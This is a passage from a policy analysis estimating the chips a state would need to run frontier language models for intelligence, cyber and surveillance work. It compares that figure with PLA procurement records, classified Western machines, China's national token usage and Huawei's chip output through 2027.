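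Rental prices give a rough idea of the full cost. Chen and colleagues report that renting an A100 or H100 costs between $1.50 and $7 an hour. At those prices, 1,610 chips would cost $21 million to $99 million a year. A state would more likely buy its own chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, including servers and network equipment, they would cost about $48 million. Secure buildings and engineers with clearances might double that, but a large military could still easily afford it.

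### Which assumptions matter most

The central workload needs 138 chips. The next table shows how that number changes when one assumption changes at a time, and ranks the assumptions by how far they can raise it.

| Assumption | Range tried | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the programmes | low to high cases | 9 to 3,610 |
| Speed of each chip | high to low rates | 37 to 1,230 |
| Reserve, spares, backup site and separate networks | none to all | 138 to 1,230 |
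| Material that passes the filter | 1% of messages to all messages and video | 125 to 890 |
| Utilisation | 60% to 10% | 69 to 415 |
| Reuse of repeated input | full to none | 138 to 340 |
| Translation | summaries only to every filtered message | 138 to 230 |
| Tokens per dollar in flaw searches and exploits | a fifth to five times the estimate | 123 to 213 |

The size of the programmes has the largest effect on the number of chips needed, but the state chooses that size. The speed of each chip is uncertain, largely because it depends on how quickly users want replies. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per chip, but only 74 when each user receives 50 tokens a second.

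Tests of V4-Pro on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, suggest that the central rates are about right. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) gives up to 8,450 input tokens a second per eight-chip server in one set-up and 4,670 output tokens in another, or about 1,060 and 580 per chip. The 910C has about five times the H20's computing speed and two thirds of its memory bandwidth. Adjusted for those differences and for K3's larger size, the results correspond to roughly 2,500 input and 220 output tokens a second on a 910C. LMSYS develops the SGLang serving software and tuned each set-up for its task, so an ordinary team should expect lower rates.

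Secrecy and redundancy can raise the number of chips needed as much as slow software can. Even if engineers doubled the speed of every chip, the ten extra networks would still need 400 chips, because each network must hold a full copy of the model.

A larger stolen model, with a hypothetical 10 trillion weights, would need at least 114 chips per installation instead of 32. If each chip's speed also fell in proportion to the model's size, and adaptation took four CloudMatrix384 systems, the central fleet would grow from 1,600 chips to about 6,000.

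Several bad assumptions together would have a much greater effect. At the low rates, the high workloads would need about 30,000 chips, or 72,000 with spares and a backup site. That combination is unlikely because programmes that large would have enough requests to fill their batches. It could happen, though, if the software for a new model worked badly for months.

### Where tens of thousands of chips begin

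At the central rates and 30 per cent utilisation, 10,000 working chips can generate 52 billion tokens a day or process 520 billion new input tokens. If the 10,000 must include spares and a backup site, these figures fall to about 22 billion and 216 billion. Each workload in this table would by itself occupy roughly 10,000 working chips.

| Use | Daily workload for about 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 23 times the very large programme, with about 11,500 networks under attack |
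| War games | 300,000 games with four roles and ten turns |
| Messages | full translation of 95 million messages |
| Video | 10,000 cameras, with the model reading 2.4 frames a second from each |
| Staff agents | 10,000 officers, each with an agent working for eight hours |

Hacking and war games fall far below this threshold. Most organisations would run out of targets or operators long before they could attack 11,500 networks at once, and the average of 300,000 games is hardly more useful than the average of 1,000. A service that filters its messages and video also stays well below it.

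Mass surveillance could easily exceed it. ChinaTalk allots 45,000 H100-equivalents, or about 56,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, to a mixed category of government surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems. ChinaTalk is less confident in this figure than in any of its others. Much of the possible demand comes from recognising people in footage from 600 to 700 million cameras, which is a different task from sorting a spy agency's intercepts.

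Among ordinary military uses, agents for staff officers come closest to the threshold. The estimate in the table assumes that each agent uses tokens as fast as the busiest hacking agent in the Fudan tests. Office agents might use a tenth as many, in which case the same 10,000 officers would need about 1,000 chips. But 100,000 officers would need about 10,000 chips even at this lower rate.

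## What armed forces and intelligence agencies have bought so far

The fleets estimated above range from 180 chips to about 11,000. Few governments publish what they buy for intelligence work, but China's military advertises some of its purchases, and researchers have collected thousands of the notices. The notices that include a number of chips usually list between two and a few dozen. All the visible orders together probably come to a few thousand chips, and many of those chips do work unrelated to language models.

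### The jobs the PLA has advertised

CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders (public notices inviting companies to bid for work) that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick them from a larger set, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include robots and virtual reality. Most of the tenders had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than large deployments. The researchers largely left semiconductor orders for later work, so the study tells us more about what the PLA wants to do than about how many chips it has.

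One tender for a security system on military bases called for more than 1,000 cameras, as many video feeds as in the central triage estimate. But the system was meant to recognise faces and number plates, which calls for small specialised models rather than a frontier model.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describe more recent tenders for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, which is close to the triage work estimated above. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that worked with DeepSeek and other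 large models and offered "intelligent penetration". Other tenders asked for models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda.

Demand for DeepSeek grew during 2025. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement notices in six months for tools built on its models. Reuters found a dozen such tenders that year and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times. The preference for DeepSeek makes domestic chips easier to use, because DeepSeek has published code for running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

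### Orders for Nvidia chips

McFaul and Bresnick mention hundreds of tenders for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They describe three in detail.

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to study electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two small language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Five H100s could hold both models even at two bytes per weight. The sixteen together could hold DeepSeek-R1 but not Kimi K3.

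Another tender, in July 2025, was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick don't say how many chips the server would have, but such servers usually have eight.

The third request, from July 2024, is harder to convert into a number of chips. A PLA unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer whose operator could also supply Nvidia V100s or A100s. Supercomputing centres usually count the cores of ordinary processors, and a server may have about a hundred of them. The order would then equal about a dozen servers running for a year. If "core" meant a whole accelerator, which is unlikely, it would equal 1,140 chips running for a year.

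Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), written for the corporate-intelligence company WireScreen, surveys more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a particular accelerator. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 (a version Nvidia made to comply with the first export controls) in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These figures count records, and a single record can cover two chips or several hundred.

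The table lists the orders whose size is known or can be estimated.

| Buyer | Order | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | H100s | 16 |
| Cyberspace Force unit, January 2024 | four A100 servers | about 32, at eight per server |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, 2026 | H200s, A100s and A800s, mostly rented | about 58 |
| Universities and research institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | restricted American chips | at least 56 |
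| Joint Logistics Support Force | 20 million yuan of rented chip time | about 210 for a year |
| National University of Defense Technology | cluster of 474 nodes | unknown, about 3,800 at eight per node |

Costello found that the Cyberspace Force, the PLA branch responsible for cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, bought more American AI technology than any other branch. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the force's tender for the four servers required them to run hashcat. This program cracks passwords by trying enormous numbers of possibilities and doesn't need a language model.

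Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, does research on missiles and military aircraft and has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. Its management school bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. One of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

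The figure of 56 chips comes from *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet by C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit trade. The institutions paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip, which is also the hardware cost per chip assumed for the central fleet. One state institute bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". C4ADS (2026) said in a longer report in September that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Many Chinese universities have such ties, so not every purchase was necessarily military.

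The largest contract in WireScreen's records is for the 474-node cluster. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, agreed to pay 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for it. WireScreen's announcement doesn't specify how many accelerators each node has, if any. The price averages about 835,000 yuan per node, less than Northwestern Polytechnical paid for two H200s, so the nodes are unlikely to have held eight of Nvidia's best chips each. At $30,000 per chip, the whole sum would have bought about 1,800 chips.

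### The turn to Huawei

Chinese chips were almost absent from these records in 2020. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 66,000 purchase records from that year from PLA units and state-owned defence companies. It identified 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed, and found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei or four other Chinese designers. The 97 included reprogrammable chips as well as the graphics processors that now run most language models. Probably none of them needed an export licence at the time, so the buyers had little reason to look for a substitute.

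The Jamestown Foundation reported that by October 2025 Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company whose computing systems rely mainly on Huawei processors and Ascend chips, had won defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for AI hardware. Its customers included the PLA and the state-owned space company CASC. At $30,000 a chip, a contract of 20 million to 90 million yuan would buy roughly 100 to 400 chips, or fewer if some of the money was spent on ordinary servers. Jamestown concluded that defence demand for domestic AI hardware was already substantial.

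Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown researcher who analysed several hundred tenders, told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters couldn't confirm this trend but found PLA-affiliated organisations seeking and using Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick also found that many tenders require domestic technology.

Patent applications still mention Nvidia's chips more often than Huawei's. Reuters counted 35 applications over two years that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Ascend chips, all from the National University of Defense Technology and a group of seven sanctioned universities that includes Northwestern Polytechnical. But patents are a poor guide to current purchases, because researchers file them after the work is done and Reuters couldn't tell whether the universities had bought their A100s before the export controls began.

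The PLA has practical reasons to keep looking for American chips. Huawei's and Cambricon's products still trail Nvidia's and AMD's, according to a US congressional commission's annual report described in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Most research software also supports Nvidia hardware first. A laboratory that requests sixteen H100s may only want to avoid weeks of debugging, so its request is weak evidence that Huawei chips could not do the job.

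Nvidia says that the PLA doesn't depend on its products. In The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, a spokesperson dismissed the idea that China's military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said that China has millions of domestic chips to spare. Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls, and "a few dozen" is lower than the total in WireScreen's records. The claim that domestic chips could cover military needs is more plausible, and depends on how many chips Chinese factories make.

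### Classified machines in the United States and France

The best-documented state-owned computer that runs a frontier company's model is Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an accelerator of the H100's generation. The laboratory moved the machine to a classified network in 2025 and by August was using it to run o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use it.

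If each superchip counts as one H100, Venado is equivalent to about 3,200 of Huawei's 910C chips, twice the central fleet. But Los Alamos chose that size for scientific computing, not to serve a language model. The machine was installed in 2024, and its work now includes studies of how plutonium ages. The laboratory doesn't say how many of the chips run o3, and it could be only a few dozen. Venado is better evidence that a government can run a leading closed model on its own classified computer, without sending secret data to the developer's commercial service.

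France built its classified supercomputer, Asgard, specifically for military AI. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces ordered it in 2024 from a partnership of Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecoms company Orange. The ministry and its AI agency inaugurated it in September 2025 at Mont-Valérien, near Paris. OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025) calls it the most powerful of its kind in Europe. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, it has no connection to outside networks and trains models on radar, sonar, video and electronic-warfare recordings. Army Recognition gives no chip count, and even a confirmed count would be a poor guide to how many chips inference needs, because much of Asgard's work is training.

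### Secret orders, rented chips and missing deliveries

Public tenders probably miss the most sensitive purchases. CSET's collection contains no classified documents, and a signals-intelligence unit has reason not to advertise a system it wants to hide. CSET also thinks the PLA publishes tenders partly to reach companies that have never worked for it, so purchases from long-standing state suppliers may be under-represented. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, close to three quarters of the 338 organisations that won AI contracts reported no state ownership, which may partly reflect where the PLA advertises.

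Even published orders can be hard to recognise. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so the purchase looked domestic. The Wire China reports that a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a contract for building work. Searches for Nvidia's model names miss most Huawei orders, so counts based on such searches make the PLA look more dependent on American chips than it is.

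Rented chips are even harder to count. The Joint Logistics Support Force signed a 20-million-yuan agreement with Paratera, a commercial provider, to run jobs on chips in a civilian data centre. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school paid about 11 yuan per chip-hour, assuming each of its contracts covered one server. At that price, 20 million yuan would rent about 210 H200s for a year. The pool of chips for rent is much larger. AsiaOne cites a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips, enough for about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. A military unit can't safely process its most secret material in a commercial data centre, but it could rent chips there to adapt a model or search public software for flaws.

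Other problems make the count too high. The records in WireScreen's study include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but don't document final delivery. The Wire China says the records don't show whether controlled chips reached the Chinese military, though Costello told The New York Times that they prove "directly and irrefutably" that American technology equips it. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Cyberspace Force, had to reissue several tenders in another form after suppliers couldn't complete them, so one purchase may appear more than once.

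McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter limits on American chips, acknowledge that public tenders can't show how much the PLA uses them. They announced a fuller study of the PLA's requests for computing power, but it isn't among the September 2026 publications on CSET's *Reports* page.

### How many chips the visible orders add up to

The records still allow a rough estimate of the total. Apart from the cluster and the rented chip time, single orders of known size range from two chips to about 32. If the 540 records that name an accelerator covered two chips each, the total would be about 1,100. It would be 4,300 at eight chips each, the number in one standard server, and 17,000 at 32. Eight is the most plausible average, and failed and repeated orders would lower the total. The defence university's cluster could add as many as 3,800 chips, and the known contracts for Huawei hardware a few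 hundred more. The visible purchases therefore amount to dozens of chips per order and probably several thousand in all, spread over seven years and many buyers.

Many of the several thousand chips are A100s, which are slower than H100s, and the chips are scattered among laboratories, universities and military units. They would be enough for the central fleet if they were new and in a few places. A single server with eight 80 GB chips can hold DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Kimi K3 needs about 50 such chips at one byte per weight. Of the orders in the table, only the cluster and perhaps the rented chip time were large enough to run K3 in one place, and WireScreen doesn't link either to a language model.

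The PLA could have a use for the chips even though its orders were small. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. That scale may be right for a company that trains frontier models or serves the public, but it is about 60 times the central fleet for the narrow uses.

The PLA may have built a fleet of that size from Huawei chips without it appearing in these records, or it may not have built one yet. Cost is unlikely to have stopped the PLA, since the defence university's cluster cost $55 million, more than the estimated $48 million for the central fleet's hardware.

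## How many chips economy-wide use needs

Serving a whole economy takes at least several hundred thousand chips. The most detailed public estimate for China is ChinaTalk's demand model, which Nick Corvino published in April 2026. Corvino estimated how much work China's AI chips do, measured in H100-equivalents, and then allowed for idle chips in two steps.

| Step | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
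|---|---|---|
| Inference running continuously | sum of all uses | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference | divide by 55% utilisation | 431,000 |
| With chips for training | add 128,000 | 558,000 |
| All chips owned | divide by 20% whole-fleet utilisation | 2.8 million |

### What the chips do

Three categories account for just over half of the inference.

| Use | H100-equivalents running | Share of inference |
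|---|---|---|
| Business services | 50,000 | 21% |
| Surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial systems | 45,000 | 19% |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 13% |
| Everything else, including chatbots and video generation | 112,000 | 47% |

For business services, Corvino started from OpenAI's large customers, added a rough allowance for its American competitors, and assumed that Chinese companies use about 40 per cent as much as American ones. The result could be from 20,000 to 70,000 chips. Recommendation systems, which choose what people see on apps such as Douyin and Taobao, run day and night, but often on specialised chips that could not run a large language model. Some of the 30,000 chips attributed to these systems may therefore not belong in the count.

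Corvino's least certain figure, 45,000 for surveillance and military-adjacent work, is about 35 times the central estimate for the narrow fleet in the same units. ChinaTalk does not separate military use from cameras and factories, so the figure does not show how much the armed forces use.

The estimate for casual users also appears to contain a mistake. Corvino assumes that 300 million people each use about 1,000 tokens a day and that this takes about 1,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate Corvino uses for businesses, 0.8 million tokens per H100-equivalent hour, it would take 15,600. Much smaller AI models could explain the difference, but Corvino doesn't mention them.

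The training estimate starts with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half, assuming that Chinese laboratories understate how much computing they use. Corvino then estimated the number and size of training runs at five large companies, ten medium-sized laboratories and five state or military-adjacent organisations. The total is 298 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 71 runs of V3's adjusted size. If training chips are active for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, this work needs 128,000 chips.

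### The whole-fleet figure

Dividing by 0.55 and then by 0.2 means that the economy needs about nine H100-equivalents for each one running, so doubling the surveillance category would add about 400,000 to the total. The total depends far more on the assumed whole-fleet utilisation. Corvino considers 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

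Corvino's use of the 20 per cent figure also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the figure as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment. By that definition, the number to divide by 0.2 is the number of chips running, which is 237,000 for inference plus an average over the year of 34,000 for training. That gives about 1.4 million chips. Corvino instead divides 558,000, which already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips that stand idle for two thirds of the year. The result is a fleet of 2.8 million, in which only about one chip in ten is working on average.

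The 20 per cent could instead mean the share of chips in service, with the other four fifths in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. That many idle chips would be hard to reconcile with the later shortage of computing power. By November 2026, capacity could not grow fast enough to meet demand, so operators had to get more out of the chips they had, according to a state television report relayed in 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). This reading was easier to believe in 2024, when China had more computing power than it could use. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* relays a forecast that the surplus would end in mid-2025.

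*我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports from an industry ministry briefing that data centre racks are 71.4 per cent full. This is not a direct measurement of utilisation, because a full rack can still be idle.

Aqib Zakaria's separate count of China's chip supply for ChinaTalk also came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria and Corvino compared results only after finishing, but the match is weak evidence for the individual assumptions, because any supply count between 1.9 and 5.6 million would have fitted Corvino's plausible range. The totals also cover different things, since about a million of Zakaria's H100-equivalents are chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, whereas Corvino's last step concerns chips China has bought. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

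### Tokens processed in China each day

Official token counts offer a check that doesn't depend on whole-fleet utilisation. They have grown extremely fast, and the latest ones conflict.

| Date | National total a day | ByteDance's Doubao models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 30 trillion | under 18 trillion |
| December 2025 | 100 trillion | |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | over 120 trillion |
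| June 2026 | over 175 trillion, or about 500 trillion | 180 trillion |

The figures up to March come from China's National Data Administration (TechNode, *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand*, 2025; CnTechPost, *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth*, 2026). For June, a research institute under the industry ministry gives over 175 trillion tokens a day (IT之家, *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿*, 2026). Another government institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gives about 500 trillion (金融界, *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍*, 2026).

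Neither June figure fits well with the numbers for Doubao, the models behind ByteDance's chatbot. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) reports 180 trillion tokens a day for Doubao, slightly more than the lower national total. In March, CGTN (2026) put Doubao at over 120 trillion of the country's 140 trillion, which left about 20 trillion for all other models. If the higher June total of 500 trillion is right, use of those other models grew sixteenfold in three months, to 320 trillion.

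A more likely explanation is that the institutes changed what they count. 虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026) points out that Google reported two totals this year, about 28 trillion tokens a day for outside developers who pay to use its models and 107 trillion across all its products. China's 500 trillion may similarly include AI features inside search engines and other apps.

### From national totals to chips

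A reader commented at ChinaTalk that Corvino's model has too few chips, but the objection relies on a processing rate that is too low for traffic that is mostly input. At that rate, 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100-equivalent, processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take 7.3 million H100-equivalents, 31 times the 237,000 in the model.

The chip time needed to process a million tokens depends heavily on the mix of repeated input, fresh input and output. In February 2025, 44 per cent of DeepSeek's tokens were repeated input, 34 per cent fresh input and 22 per cent output, based on the totals in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's own account. At the central planning rates for Chinese chips, a million tokens of that chat traffic occupy one chip for 21 minutes. A million tokens of the agent mix from the cyber estimates, which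 is 93 per cent repeated input, take two minutes.

The next table converts both June totals into installed H100-equivalents. The first four rows use the planning rates, 55 per cent utilisation and 0.8 H100s per Chinese chip. The last row uses DeepSeek's actual results of 776 billion tokens in a day on at most 2,224 H800s, which have about the same computing speed as H100s.

| Basis for the conversion | 175 trillion tokens a day | 500 trillion tokens a day |
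|---|---|---|
| Central rates, chat mix | 3.7 million | 10.6 million |
| Central rates, agent mix | 370,000 | 1.1 million |
| High rates, chat mix | 840,000 | 2.4 million |
| High rates, agent mix | 88,000 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek's service in February 2025 | 500,000 | 1.4 million |

The 10.6 million figure is impossible because it is several times the number of chips China has. The central rates are for a model as large as Kimi K3, whereas most public traffic probably goes to smaller models on busy servers. DeepSeek's results are the best guide because they come from a real service with many users. They suggest that China's June traffic needed between 500,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The same results give about 400,000 for March's 140 trillion tokens, close to Corvino's 431,000. The agreement is partly luck, because Corvino's figure also covers recommendation, surveillance and other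 work that may not appear in token counts.

Since DeepSeek published those numbers, servers have begun to reuse more text and the software has improved, both of which raise output per chip. But replies are also faster, which lowers it. The Chinese services that the Academy monitored averaged 78 tokens a second in August 2026, according to 金融界, compared with DeepSeek's 20 to 22.

### Growth in 2026

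Corvino also calculated how many chips China would need by the end of 2026 if inference grew by a factor of 2, 5 or 10 and training stayed the same.

| Growth in inference | Installed for inference and training | All chips owned, at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 558,000 | 2.8 million |
| 2× | 990,000 | 5 million |
| 5× | 2.3 million | 11 million |
| 10× | 4.4 million | 22 million |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that the whole world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the time, which is less than the number in the last row. Corvino thought growth on that scale was unlikely by the end of the year.

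Token use has grown at least as fast as the middle scenario. In the year to June 2026, the national total rose sixfold by the lower count and seventeenfold by the higher one. Doubao's traffic, which one company presumably counts consistently, rose more than tenfold, including growth of half between March and June.

The number of chips has grown much more slowly. According to 周 and 唐, the industry ministry's figure for AI computing capacity inside China rose by 177 per cent over the same year, to 2.8 times its earlier level. It reached the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s, a fifth of what the 5× scenario requires. If the counts are comparable at all, each unit of capacity therefore handled two to six times as many tokens as a year earlier.

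Agents explain part of that gain, because most of their tokens are repeated input. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) cites agents as a source of the growing demand. Software also contributed to the gain. 第一财经 describes a system called Mooncake that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and handles 75 per cent more requests on the same hardware.

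Judging by prices, these gains have not kept up with demand. The average price of Chinese model services, adjusted for comparability, rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to 金融界. Better models may account for some of the increase, but a doubling after two years of price cuts probably also reflects a shortage of chips. Corvino's 5× or 10× scenario is closest for tokens, and the 2× scenario is closest for chips.

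### AI agents for 100 million workers

Agents could make future demand much larger. Suppose 100 million Chinese workers each have an agent that runs for two hours of an eight-hour day. If those hours are spread evenly, 25 million agents run at once.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a leading agent writes 100 tokens a second. This fits the hacking agents in the Fudan tests, which would have written 53 to 146 a second if 2 per cent of their tokens were output. With the same mix, an agent also reads 250 fresh tokens a second. At the central rates, it uses an eighth of a chip for reading and half a chip for writing, which together equal 0.5 H100-equivalents. The 25 million agents would therefore need 12.5 million H100-equivalents. At the high rates they would need 3 million, nearly twice the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs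 don't use most AI compute* estimates for all of OpenAI. The agents would process 3,600 trillion tokens a day, seven times the higher count for June.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a lower central figure using a different method. It compares the tokens a model processes with those a person processes by reading, thinking and writing, and assumes that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. The median result was 7.4 million digital workers, according to a summary by besthub.dev, so agents doing the work of 25 million people would need 1.6 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch's 90 per cent range runs from 0.4 million to about 300 million workers, so the requirement could be anywhere from 40,000 to 30 million. Until companies publish how much their office agents run, 3 to 12.5 million H100-equivalents is a rough planning range for this scenario.

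### Economy-wide needs compared with the narrow fleets

The narrow fleets of 180, 1,610 and 11,400 Chinese chips are equivalent to about 140, 1,300 and 9,100 H100s. The table shows three measures of economy-wide use in 2026 divided by each of these H100 figures.

| Economy-wide measure | Low narrow fleet | Central narrow fleet | High narrow fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino's installed inference chips (431,000) | 3,000 times | 330 times | 47 times |
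| June's 500 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's efficiency (1.4 million) | 10,000 times | 1,100 times | 160 times |
| Corvino's total for all chips owned (2.8 million) | 19,000 times | 2,200 times | 310 times |

The last row includes training and idle chips and probably overstates the total, so the first two rows are better for comparing inference needs. In those rows, economy-wide use needs roughly 300 to 1,100 times as many chips as the central narrow fleet, and about 50 to 160 times as many as the deliberately wasteful high one. Even on the smallest economy-wide estimate, a state could assemble the central fleet with one in every 330 of the chips that already serve its companies and consumers.

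## How many chips China makes and who gets them

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, or 4,100 a day. The central fleet of 1,610 chips is less than half a day's output. But Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, so any that the state takes for intelligence work would otherwise go to another customer.

### Production from 2025 to 2027

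Most public estimates cover only Huawei. Epoch AI calculates the company's output from the memory available to it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote for SemiAnalysis, uses much the same method. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, starts from published production targets and adds a high case with twice as many chips.

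The table gives the number of chips, with H100-equivalents in brackets. The conversion is based only on computing speed, so a 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, a 950 as 0.5 and a 910B as 0.38.

| Estimate for Huawei | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 800,000 (550,000) | 1.5 million (880,000) | |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 (550,000) | 250,000–300,000 (190,000–230,000) | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 (300,000) | 1 million (630,000) | 2 million (1 million) |
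| McGuire, high case | 800,000 (610,000) | 2 million (1.3 million) | 4 million (2 million) |
| **Best estimate** | **800,000 (550,000)** | **1.5 million (880,000)** | **1.5 million (0.8–1.2 million)** |

The first two estimates for 2026 are closer than they look because Patel and colleagues counted only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects 240,000 of those, and the remaining chips in its total use other memory.

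| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the year's chips depend on foreign memory. Epoch calls its figures for smuggled memory highly speculative, but its estimate of total chips matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

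McGuire's median case for 2025 now looks too low. He described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, and said SemiAnalysis had forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips that year. But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000 for 2025, and their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026. The agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese memory production.

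The estimates differ because of factory yield, foreign dies and memory. Yield is the share of dies that work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts it below 50 per cent at SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, and at 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. A defect rate that leaves 70 per cent of small phone processors working would leave only 18 per cent of 910C dies working, and 35 per cent of the smaller dies in the 950. Huawei got around this for a while by obtaining 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, so estimates that count only SMIC's dies are too low for 2024 and 2025. Finished chips also need memory. Chinese companies acquired 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly before American controls took effect at the end of 2024,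 enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Estimates for 2026 depend on how much of that stockpile remains, how much more smugglers bring in, and whether the forecaster includes chips with slower memory.

The best estimate for 2027 comes from extrapolating Epoch's inputs. Epoch expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Epoch allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip and assumes that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75 to 70 per cent as rivals compete for it. If CXMT expands steadily, Huawei will have about 3.4 times as much Chinese HBM for its 2027 chips as for its 2026 ones, enough for some 800,000 950DTs. Another 750,000 950PRs would bring the total back to about 1.5 million chips. Together they would have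 the computing power of about 800,000 H100s, or more if Huawei replaces some of them with its faster 960.

Other Chinese makers sell many chips, but weaker ones. ChinaTalk counted the domestic chips that China had acquired up to roughly the end of 2025:

| Maker | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
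| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 37,000 |

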